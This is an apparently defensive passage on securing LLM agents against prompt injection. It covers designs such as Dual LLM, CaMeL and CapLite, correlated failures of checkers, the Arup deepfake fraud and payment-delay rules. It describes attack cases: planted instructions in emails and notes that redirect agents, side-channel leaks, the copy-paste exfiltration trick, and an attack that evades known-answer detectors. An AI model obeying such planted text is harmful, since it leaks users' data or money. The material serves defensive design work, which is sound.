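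Labels of this kind are lost when text passes through a language model, because the model draws on everything in its context at once. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that a checker that sees only the tool calls can't observe how untrusted text affected them. To be safe, the checker has to give everything the model writes the label of the least trustworthy text the model has read. Designers therefore have to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the actions if that model is to stay trustworthy.

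### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting reading and acting between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes messages between the models.

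Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as $VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. When the privileged model outputs "display $VAR2", the controller shows the summary to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, that instruction never reaches the model that can delete things.

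Willison judged the design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

The paper on CaMeL, a later design, describes another weakness. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan and asks the quarantined model to find the address. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model sees only a variable name in place of the address, so it follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

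### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) lists six designs, including Willison's. In all of them, untrusted input that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility.

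| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Mislead it through the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the contents of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a simple answer, such as yes or no, which the system then combines with the others | Make the answer about one document wrong |
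| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads | Choose values that the planned actions use |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step taken before the removal |

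The choice depends on how much the agent has to learn from what it reads. A customer-service bot that only directs people to the right settings page doesn't need to learn anything from outside data, so an action selector is enough.

An agent that collects this month's invoices needs to know only whether each file is one of them. With map-reduce, an attacker can plant a hostile file that gets counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result with an actual invoice. Similarly, taking over Bernstein's picture converter gives an attacker no new abilities.

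Plan-then-execute lets an attacker do more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and sending one email to John Doe's address. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can't add a recipient or an action but can still change what the email says, so John Doe might get a message from the user's own email account asking for an urgent payment.

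### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL keeps the two models but adds labels that follow the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the planning model turns the user's request into a short program. For the request about Bob's document, it might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("latest")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
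title    = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wanted", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request alone, in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and attaches a label recording where they came from and who may read them.
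3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address. The program can require the answer to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes and so is no more trustworthy than they are. It does the same for the title.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow an email only if the recipient is on a list of addresses the user trusts.
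6. If the address isn't on the list, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

An attacker who puts a false address in the notes can still deceive the quarantined model. But the program stays the same, and the policy check in step 5 catches the address unless it is on the user's list.

The result depends on which policies someone has written. Suppose the attacker leaves Bob's address alone but changes the document's name to that of a confidential file. A policy that checks only recipients would allow the email because Bob is trusted, but one that also checks who may read the document would block it if Bob has no right to read that file. Willison worries about making users responsible for such policies, since even security professionals find them hard to think through.

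CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. The planning model needs to be capable, so it may have to run on a company's servers, but it receives only the user's request. A weaker model can read the user's documents, perhaps on the user's own machine, so the company never has to see them.

According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which nearly tripled the cost of running the model. A company might well accept the lower completion rate and higher cost for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

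FIDES, another design from 2025, also labels data for integrity and secrecy, and fixed code checks the labels at each sink. *Adaptive Evaluation* classes it as taint tracking, which means following untrusted data through a system to see what it affects. Developers can place Progent around an existing agent, but to use FIDES they have to adopt its planner, and to use CaMeL they have to rewrite the agent.

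### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

In the strictest version of the two-model design, the planning model receives no information from the text the other model reads, which makes some jobs impossible. An agent that fixes bugs, for example, has to plan its work from the bug reports, but anyone may be able to file one.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can pass the planning model only a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance. It can't pass free text. In the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads the report and returns the file name, the line number and the type of bug. The planning model uses these to decide where to look, without reading anything a stranger wrote.

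Their shopping agent handles customer reviews in a similar way. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product, and also scores its relevance. A review that tells the agent to buy something else reaches the planning model as two numbers. The team built three such agents, including one that schedules meetings, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all of them.

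The developer has to keep these forms narrow. A long enough list of numbers could spell out a sentence, one letter at a time, and a model might decode it. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit the length of lists. Limiting the size of each number would also be sensible.

A value can also have the right type and still be false. The team leaves out of scope attacks that only mislead the agent with incorrect information. A fake review can still earn a 10, and many fake reviews could get the agent to buy a bad product. The email with a thief's bank details is worse. An account number is a number, so if a developer lets the reading model pass one to the model that makes payments, the type check will accept the thief's account just as it would the supplier's.

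### CapLite

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) goes further by checking where values such as recipients, amounts, accounts and web addresses come from. These values generally have to appear in the user's own request.

A planning model receives only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a list of at most ten tool calls, leaving blanks for anything the agent has to look up. After that, nothing can add, remove or reorder the calls that change something. A reading stage then does the lookups. Another step fills the blanks by choosing from values extracted by ordinary code, and the model writes any free text, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks each action. If a sensitive value doesn't exactly match one in the request, the system must ask the user to confirm it.

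If the user types "send the agenda to bob@example.com", a hostile email can't redirect the message. For the request about Bob's document, CapLite would have to ask the user, who gave neither the address nor the document's name. If told to pay a supplier's invoice, it would likewise ask about the account number instead of paying the thief, though the user might still approve the wrong number.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with four other defences on 15 models whose weights anyone can download. Thirteen were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. The team ran 13,935 AgentDojo attacks against each defence and used the same model for every role within a defence.

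| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A permission policy | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A map of planned tool calls | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist of arguments | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
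| CapLite | A plan, which fixed code then checks | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The pattern plausibly comes from what the model writes in each system. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, it writes rules about what the agent may do, so a bad rule can let an attack through. In CaMeL, it writes the program that does the job, so a mistake usually makes the job fail. One model failed to produce a working CaMeL program 68% of the time. Larger models didn't reliably write better rules. In two model families, attacks succeeded more often against Progent and IPIGuard as the models got bigger, probably because the larger models were better at carrying out the attackers' instructions.

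CapLite's result of zero successful attacks is more convincing than most such results in this field because it follows from how the checking code works, much as a parameterised query is safe by design. When the team removed the final check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they kept the check but let the planning model add actions after reading, 53 succeeded, because an attacker could then add an action that used only values from the request.

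The guarantee still depends on accurate tool descriptions. CapLite treats a tool as harmless if its name and description both start with a verb such as "get" or "search". This rule correctly classified all 74 tools in AgentDojo, but the team assumed that their descriptions were honest. A careless or malicious supplier could describe a tool that deletes files as one that "gets" them.

CapLite also completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. In 43% of its failures when there was no attack, the plan had left out a necessary action. Another 8 to 12% came from requests for confirmation that went unanswered in the test, so results might be slightly better with users who answer them.

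These figures probably overstate how much performance such designs lose with a stronger model. Xu and colleagues tested no frontier models, and CaMeL lost far less with o3 than it did here. On the two larger of the three small Gemma 4 models, which wrote CaMeL programs fairly reliably, CaMeL beat CapLite by 12 to 14 points. A CaMeL program can go through a list of records and act differently on each, which CapLite's plan can't do. CapLite may therefore suit small models on a phone or laptop best, and CaMeL may be better where a capable planning model is available.

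### What still gets through

All of these designs let an attacker influence some of what the agent does. CapLite restricts recipients and amounts but not dates, times or the text of messages. A malicious email can't make it invite a stranger to a meeting, but might make it schedule the meeting for the wrong day. Malicious text can also change which files the agent looks up.

Information can leak without anyone copying it, through what is called a side channel. Suppose a user's request leads to a program that opens a supplier's web page only if the company's bank balance is above $1 million. The web address contains no private data, so it passes a check, but whoever runs the page learns something about the balance from the visit. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. In one, an attacker makes a program stop with an error only when a private value meets some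 condition, so an outsider can learn about that value by seeing whether a later step happens. An interpreter could track such indirect effects too, but it would be larger and harder to verify.

The labels can be wrong from the start. These systems generally treat whatever the user types as trustworthy, though the user may have pasted in a stranger's message. A shared document that the user created may also contain a paragraph that someone else added. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports that the deployed form of FIDES treats data that someone forgot to label as trusted. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so an attacker may be the first to notice a missing label.

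An attacker may also not need the agent to take a forbidden action, because the agent's answer can persuade its user to do the harm. A quarantined model that reads the email about the supplier's new bank account can accurately summarise it as "the supplier has changed banks; please use this account". An employee who trusts the assistant may then make the payment. CaMeL's developers exclude such attacks from its goals. Xu and colleagues left 20 AgentDojo cases out of each model's attack count because the attacker wanted only a sentence in the final answer, which CapLite doesn't defend against.

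In a variant Willison described in 2023, the hostile text has the assistant encode the user's private data as a string of characters that look meaningless, then tell the user to paste it into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey. The system itself sends nothing, and the user may not realise what the string contains. Willison is usually sceptical of using models to detect attacks, but he thought one might help here by warning people about suspicious requests to copy and paste. It could err on the side of caution because a false alarm would only be a minor annoyance.

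### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to separating reading from acting is that many people want agents because they can act on what they read. A user might say, "Read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar." A design that keeps the email from affecting any action can't do this. *Adaptive Evaluation* calls such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

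*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* compares the problem to software that loads new code while it is running. Web browsers do this on almost every page, running code from strangers under restrictions that depend on which site it came from. An agent that follows instructions it finds while working does something similar, but usually without a reliable record of who wrote them or a firm sandbox to contain them. A website's owner also chooses which outside code to include, whereas people often give agents vague requests and expect them to find the missing instructions.

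Some of these jobs need less outside text than they seem to. For the meeting request, the quarantined model could return true or false, a date, a time and a length, and ordinary code could add the entry. A stranger could then add a false meeting, but many calendar programs already let strangers do that by sending an invitation. The developer should leave out the email's own title for the meeting, or label it as a stranger's text. Otherwise the next agent that reads the calendar might follow an instruction hidden in the title.

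This works only if the developer knows in advance what kind of answer the job requires. An installation guide, for example, can't be reduced to a date and a few choices. For such jobs, CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve the action, but the text may deceive the user too, and the user may be tired of answering questions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply to the objection by giving up on the general-purpose agent, at least for now, and asking which useful agents can be made safe. This approach is reasonable for a company that can list the jobs it wants done. The company could use a strict design for the agent that pays invoices and leave the agent that drafts replies undivided, as long as a person approves each draft before it is sent. The approach is less helpful to someone who wants a single assistant for everything.

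Agents that operate a screen are especially hard to divide. CaMeL and FIDES assume that an agent has tools with clear meanings, such as "send an email to this address". A browser agent clicks at a point on the screen, and often can't tell where to click until it sees the page, which may contain a stranger's text. ceLLMate can block forbidden requests that the browser sends to websites, but this does not separate reading from acting. If the model that reads the page also chooses the next click, hostile text can still steer it towards anything the policy allows.

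## Requiring a second, independent check

CaMeL can prompt the user to approve an email to an unfamiliar address, and CapLite prompts the user about an account number they never typed. In both designs, the user is a second check on something a deceived model may have proposed. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock, and it works only if whatever fools the first keyholder doesn't also fool the second. A designer has to decide which actions justify a second approval and find an approver with a separate way to check the facts.

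### What a second check is worth

Suppose each of two checks wrongly approves 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of attacks get past both. If the second check fails in 60% of the cases where the first does, 0.6% get past both, sixty times as many.

| Chance that the second check fails when the first has failed | Attacks that pass both | Per million attacks |
|---|---|---|
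| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 100% (both always fail together) | 1% | 10,000 |

An attack passes both checks with probability *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the first check fails and *q* is the chance that the second also fails when the first does. Testing each check separately doesn't reveal *q*. In every row of the table, each check misses 1% of attacks when tested alone.

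*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the limits on how often two checks with error rates of 10% and 5% can fail together. If their errors were independent, both would fail 0.5% of the time, but the true figure could be as high as 5%, because they can't both fail more often than the better check does. If an action needs both approvals, adding the second check therefore can't let more attacks through, unless it makes the people running the first check careless.

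A second check also takes time and sometimes blocks legitimate actions. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a fraud that the first check misses, and each one costs $50,000. The expected loss is $5 per payment. A second check with a *q* of 1% would save $4.95, and one with a *q* of 60% would save only $2. If the check is a phone call that takes $4 of somebody's time, it is worth making only if *q* is 1%. For $50 refunds with the same rate of missed fraud, the expected loss is half a cent, so no check by a person would pay for itself.

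When a single fraud could ruin the company, a second approval can be worth far more than the expected losses it prevents. It also often costs less to check a rarer action. A supplier might change banks once in ten years, so a company can phone to confirm every change of bank details without phoning about every invoice.

### Separation of duty in accounting

Companies divided authority in this way long before they had computers. David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They called it separation of duty, in which a company divides a transaction into steps and gives each to a different person.

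In their example, buying something takes four steps. One employee authorises the order, another records that the goods have arrived, another records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment if the three records match. An employee who could do all four could order from a fictitious company and pay it for nothing. When four people share the work, several of them would have to conspire to commit this fraud.

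The same arrangement protects against deception because the employees check different evidence. A forged invoice may convince the clerk who records invoices, but the warehouse clerk will have no delivery that matches it. The warehouse clerk doesn't have to be good at spotting forgeries, or even see the invoice.

But the email about a supplier's new bank account gets past all four steps. The company ordered the goods, the goods arrived and the invoice is correct. Only the account number is false, and none of the steps verifies it. To catch this, the designer has to list the facts that make a payment correct and ensure that somebody confirms each one from a source the attacker doesn't control.

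### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British design firm Arup received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, the email invited the employee to a group video call about confidential transactions. The police believe the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public recordings of the chief financial officer, so there was no real conversation. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

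The employee was suspicious at first. Dezeen, citing CNN, reports that the employee was reassured because the other people on the call looked and sounded like familiar colleagues. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* adds that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make their story more credible. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five accounts. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, explains that the employee discovered the fraud by checking with the UK head office.

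The fraudsters controlled the call and all the messages, so each new confirmation was as false as the first and *q* was close to 100%. The request may still have seemed well confirmed to the employee, because several colleagues appeared to be on the call and messages had arrived by several routes. A second employee's signature would have helped only if that person had checked the request by some means other than watching the same call.

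The check with head office was different because the employee started it, through a channel the fraudsters hadn't supplied. The same check before the first transfer would probably have saved the whole sum, and one before the second would have saved most of it. For the same reason, an accounts clerk confirming a supplier's new bank details should phone the number already on file, not one given in the email.

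Arup told Prakash that none of its internal systems had been compromised. The fraudsters didn't need to break into any of them, since the deceived employee had the authority to make the payments.

### Checking a website from several places

Certificate authorities have measured what a second check adds more carefully than most. These organisations issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real example.com. Before issuing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by giving the applicant a random value to put on the website and then fetching the page.

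An attacker can deceive the authority without touching the website. Internet networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and they largely accept these announcements without checking them. A network that announces a false route may receive the authority's request, return the expected value and get a certificate for somebody else's domain. In 2018, Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues reported in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* that they had done this to their own domain and obtained bogus certificates from all five of the largest authorities. Criminals began using the technique in 2022 and stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

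A false route often reaches only part of the internet. Birge-Lee and colleagues therefore proposed that certificate authorities fetch the page from several places, so that at least one request would probably reach the real site. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, adopted the idea, partly because of their results.

Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, simulated attacks on about a million domains to measure how much checking from several locations helped. For each domain, they counted the share of the internet's networks that could not get a false certificate. For the median domain, that share was 76% when the certificate authority checked from one location and 88% under Let's Encrypt's system. It would rise to 96.5% if Let's Encrypt required every location to agree, and to more than 99% if it also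 added two locations with other cloud companies. Requiring full agreement would need no new equipment, but a legitimate site that was briefly unreachable from one location would have to try again.

These figures leave out false routes that spread across the whole internet. Such a route deceives every location at once, so adding locations doesn't help. Cimaszewski and colleagues expect other defences, such as signed records of which network owns which addresses, to stop most of these routes.

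The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree common rules, made checks from several places compulsory in a July 2024 vote. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) records no votes against. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* phase in the rule by raising the number of remote locations that must repeat the main check:

| From | Remote locations required | Locations an attacker must deceive, including the main one |
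|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | 1 of 3 (the authority could issue despite disagreement) |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 5 of 6 |

The last column follows from the rule that one remote location may disagree when an authority uses two to five, and two may disagree when it uses six or more. An authority that goes from five remote locations to six and lets two disagree therefore gains little, because the attacker still has to deceive five locations.

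The Forum also specified when two locations count as separate, whereas few two-person rules specify when two people do. The locations must be at least 500 km apart, and since March 2026 those that agree must span at least two of the regions covered by the internet's address registries. One location may not reuse another's results, even through a shared store of recent address look-ups, since a false entry there would mislead both. An authority may retry any number of times, but it can't carry agreement over from an earlier attempt. Otherwise an attacker could deceive the locations one at a time.

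Distance doesn't guarantee independence, however. *Let's Downgrade Let's Encrypt* (2021) studied a million domains that used the authority. It showed that for more than 24.53% of them, an attacker could choose a single nameserver, the machine that gives out a website's address, and make all the locations rely on it.

### Copies, separate versions and different models

Engineers have long run several copies of a program so that the others can outvote one that breaks. This works when a disk fails because the other disks will probably keep running. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, points out that an attacker who breaks into one copy can probably break into the rest the same way. Simple copying therefore protects a system against faults but not against attacks. It can even make secrets easier to steal, since the attacker has more places to find them.

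Separately written versions of a program can still fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 of the cases at least two versions failed together, far more than independent errors would produce. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult.

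Language models share much of their training text as well as a specification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. (The 60% excludes questions that only one of the two got wrong, so it is not *q*.) More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Improving both models in a pair may therefore help less than their separate scores suggest.

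Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* models is roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *φ* was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that number above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes.

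Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on about 29 of those. A system that acted only when all nine agreed would therefore have acted on about a third of the questions and been wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are matters of opinion. But the nine models were worth only about two independent votes both on these questions and on a different task, where they were right far more often.

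These studies mostly test majority voting, which is a different rule from requiring every checker to approve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A designer can let any single objection stop a dangerous action, so that only one model has to notice the problem. The drawback is that 15 models will between them object to many harmless requests.

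### How much a different developer helps

Designers often choose a checking model from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models by measuring how often both models in a pair accepted the same false statement. With simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

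Their formula explains why. If the two checks have error rates *p₁* and *p₂* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both fail with probability

*p₁p₂* + *ρ* √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

The first term is the value that independent checks would give, and the second comes from shared mistakes. The models in the experiment were often wrong, so the first term was large and a small change in *ρ* made little difference. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its model family.

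If both checks are more accurate, with an error rate of 1% each, the first term is only 0.01%. A correlation of 0.26 adds another 0.26%, so shared mistakes cause nearly all the joint failures. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint failures by about a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%. This assumes that the correlations would be the same for more accurate models, which nobody has shown. Still, the calculation suggests that independence matters most in systems that are already fairly safe.

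Ordinary mistakes are also a mild test, because an attacker looks for inputs that fool both models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured *q* directly by testing how often an attack that works on one web agent also works on another. Attacks that fooled GPT-5 fooled other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that fooled DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model. A weaker model that double-checks a strong one would therefore catch about one in six of the attacks that the strong one misses.

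An attack that works on one model doesn't always work on another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but 95 of the successful attacks on Qwen, a Chinese model, worked on none of the closed models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in an earlier contest, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A checker from another company is therefore the better choice, but some attacks could still deceive both models, so the designer can't treat their failures as independent and multiply the two rates.

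### A second model as the checker

Many products use a second model to check messages for prompt injections before the agent reads them. One method, known-answer detection, asks the second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't return the word, it has probably obeyed an instruction in the text. Developers of such detectors reported near-perfect results. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) then presented an attack designed to evade this method. The attack reduced detection to as little as 1.5% and succeeded against the main model up to 88% of the time.

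The detector failed because it was reading the attacker's text. An attacker who knows that two models will read a message can write it to deceive both. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested had the same weakness, and OpenAI says that filters on incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks.

A designer can make the checking model more independent by changing what it reads. It could see the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the email that may have prompted the action. If the user asked for a summary and the agent proposes forwarding the inbox, the mismatch is obvious without the email. The attacker can still reach the checker through the details of the action, such as the text of an outgoing message, but has much less room to deceive it.

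This also gives the checker less information. If the user asked the agent to pay an invoice and the agent proposes a payment, the two match, even when the account belongs to a thief. Showing the checker the email wouldn't help, because it contains the same false account number. The checker needs a record that the email couldn't have changed, such as the account the company sent its last payment to.

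### Fixed rules as the checker

A few lines of ordinary code, with no model involved, can compare the account number on each payment with the company's list of suppliers and hold the payment if the account isn't listed. The wording of an email can't change the result of this check, so its failures have little to do with how convincing the attacker is. Fixed rules therefore work well alongside a language model, which can handle unusual cases but can be deceived.

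Fixed rules fail where their writers left gaps. Microsoft's list of approved image sites didn't stop EchoLeak because one approved site would fetch any address it received. An attacker can take their time looking for such a gap and, after finding one, exploit it reliably.

The rule is also only as independent as the data it uses. If the agent that reads the supplier's email can also update the supplier list, an attacker has to deceive the same agent twice, and the second time will probably be as easy as the first. The code would then find the same false number in the list and approve the payment. A reviewer should ask which people and programs can edit each list that a rule uses, and whether any of them act on what outsiders write.

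### A person as the checker

How independent a person is as a second check on a model depends on the attack. A model can mistake a stranger's message for the developer's instructions, which an employee is unlikely to do. But if a false company policy deceives the model, the employee might well believe it too.

Approving requests all day also makes people less careful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and one request results from an attack. Someone who approves everything will be right 999 times and will learn from experience that reading the requests is a waste of effort.

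Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about faulty certificates, but Firefox users clicked through only 33%. In both browsers, users clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Faulty certificates are often harmless mistakes by a website's owner, which may be why people took those warnings less seriously. The gap between the browsers suggests that the design of a warning matters too.

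People can become habituated to warnings very quickly. In a 2015 brain-imaging study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention for longer. A drop in brain activity doesn't necessarily mean a wrong decision, and neither study involved agents, but there is little reason to expect people to read an agent's hundredth request more carefully than a browser's hundredth warning.

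The obvious remedy is to ask less often. According to OpenAI, its Safe Url check on outgoing data rarely needs to intervene. OpenAI applies the same check to pages opened by its Atlas browser and to Deep Research's searches. Small applications built in ChatGPT run in a sandbox, and the user is asked for consent if they try to communicate unexpectedly. The outgoing data triggers the request, so the user is asked even when the model has been deceived and has noticed nothing suspicious.

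Showing the user the outgoing data, as Safe Url can, is also better than asking whether the agent may "continue", because the user can judge the data directly instead of relying on the agent's explanation. Many approval screens show a summary that the agent wrote. If a stranger's email has misled the agent, the agent may repeat the stranger's claims in that summary. Like the Arup employee, the person approving the action is then hearing from one source that appears to be several.

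Safe Url covers only outgoing information. For a payment, a comparable screen would show the new account number beside the previous one, along with the date the supplier's details last changed. It might also require the approver to record who confirmed the change by phone. This takes longer than clicking a button, so a company can't require it for every action, but it can for a change of bank details that comes up a few times a year.

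## Capping, delaying and undoing costly actions

A company can phone a supplier about every change of bank details because there are only a few each year. It can't phone about each of 300 small refunds a day, so some deceptions will get through. Their cost depends on how much the deceived component can spend before it reaches a limit, and on whether anyone notices while the money can still be recovered.

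### Compromise recording

Saltzer and Schroeder followed their eight principles with two ideas from physical security, and warned that neither fits computers well. One was compromise recording, which means relying on a mechanism that reliably reveals a break-in instead of a more elaborate one that prevents it. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know. Detecting the theft is enough if the owner can still respond to it, as an army can by drawing up a new plan when it learns the enemy has seen the old one.

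An intruder in a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever one can erase the records. A deceived agent's records may show nothing suspicious in the first place, because a refund to a swindler looks the same in a shop's accounts as a refund to an honest customer. The log therefore has to show what the agent was reading as well as what it did. The agent should be able to add entries but not change existing ones.

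David C suggests recording the model's tool calls and its full input and output, and working out in advance what normal activity looks like. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. With these links, staff who find a fraudulent message can trace the payments it led to and cancel any that haven't gone out.

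Such a log will hold a lot of confidential data, so few people should be able to read it. It will also hold the attackers' messages, so if the company uses another agent to search the log for signs of fraud, that agent needs the same restrictions as the first.

### The UK's bank-delay rule

Most bank security checks confirm that the right customer has asked for a payment, so they don't help when a swindler has persuaded that customer to send the money. In the UK this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The customer is the deceived component, and the bank has the last chance to stop the payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, puts consumers' losses at £460 million in 2023.

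A UK bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) have allowed it to wait longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. If a customer orders a payment on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds for suspicion and to tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do. It can then hold the money until the end of Friday.

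The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how banks treat their customers. Its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) lets a bank delay a payment only to contact the customer, or others such as the police, to decide whether to pay. An unusual payment justifies a closer look but is not necessarily suspicious. The bank must release the money as soon as it is satisfied, and must cover any interest or late-payment charges the delay causes. The FCA also expects banks to record the grounds, length and outcome of each delay.

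Delaying a payment can help because money is hard to get back once it has moved. Frontier Economics found that the banks and other firms that sent payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. But a delay of a few days helps only if somebody becomes suspicious in that time. Victims of investment scams may take as long as 18 months on average to report them, and a customer who still trusts the scammer may tell the bank to go ahead.

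It is unclear how much the power to delay has achieved. The value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, but banks gained the power in the same month that they had to start reimbursing eligible victims. Frontier Economics attributes much of the fall to reimbursement. The Treasury does not collect data on this, according to a Treasury answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Payments*.

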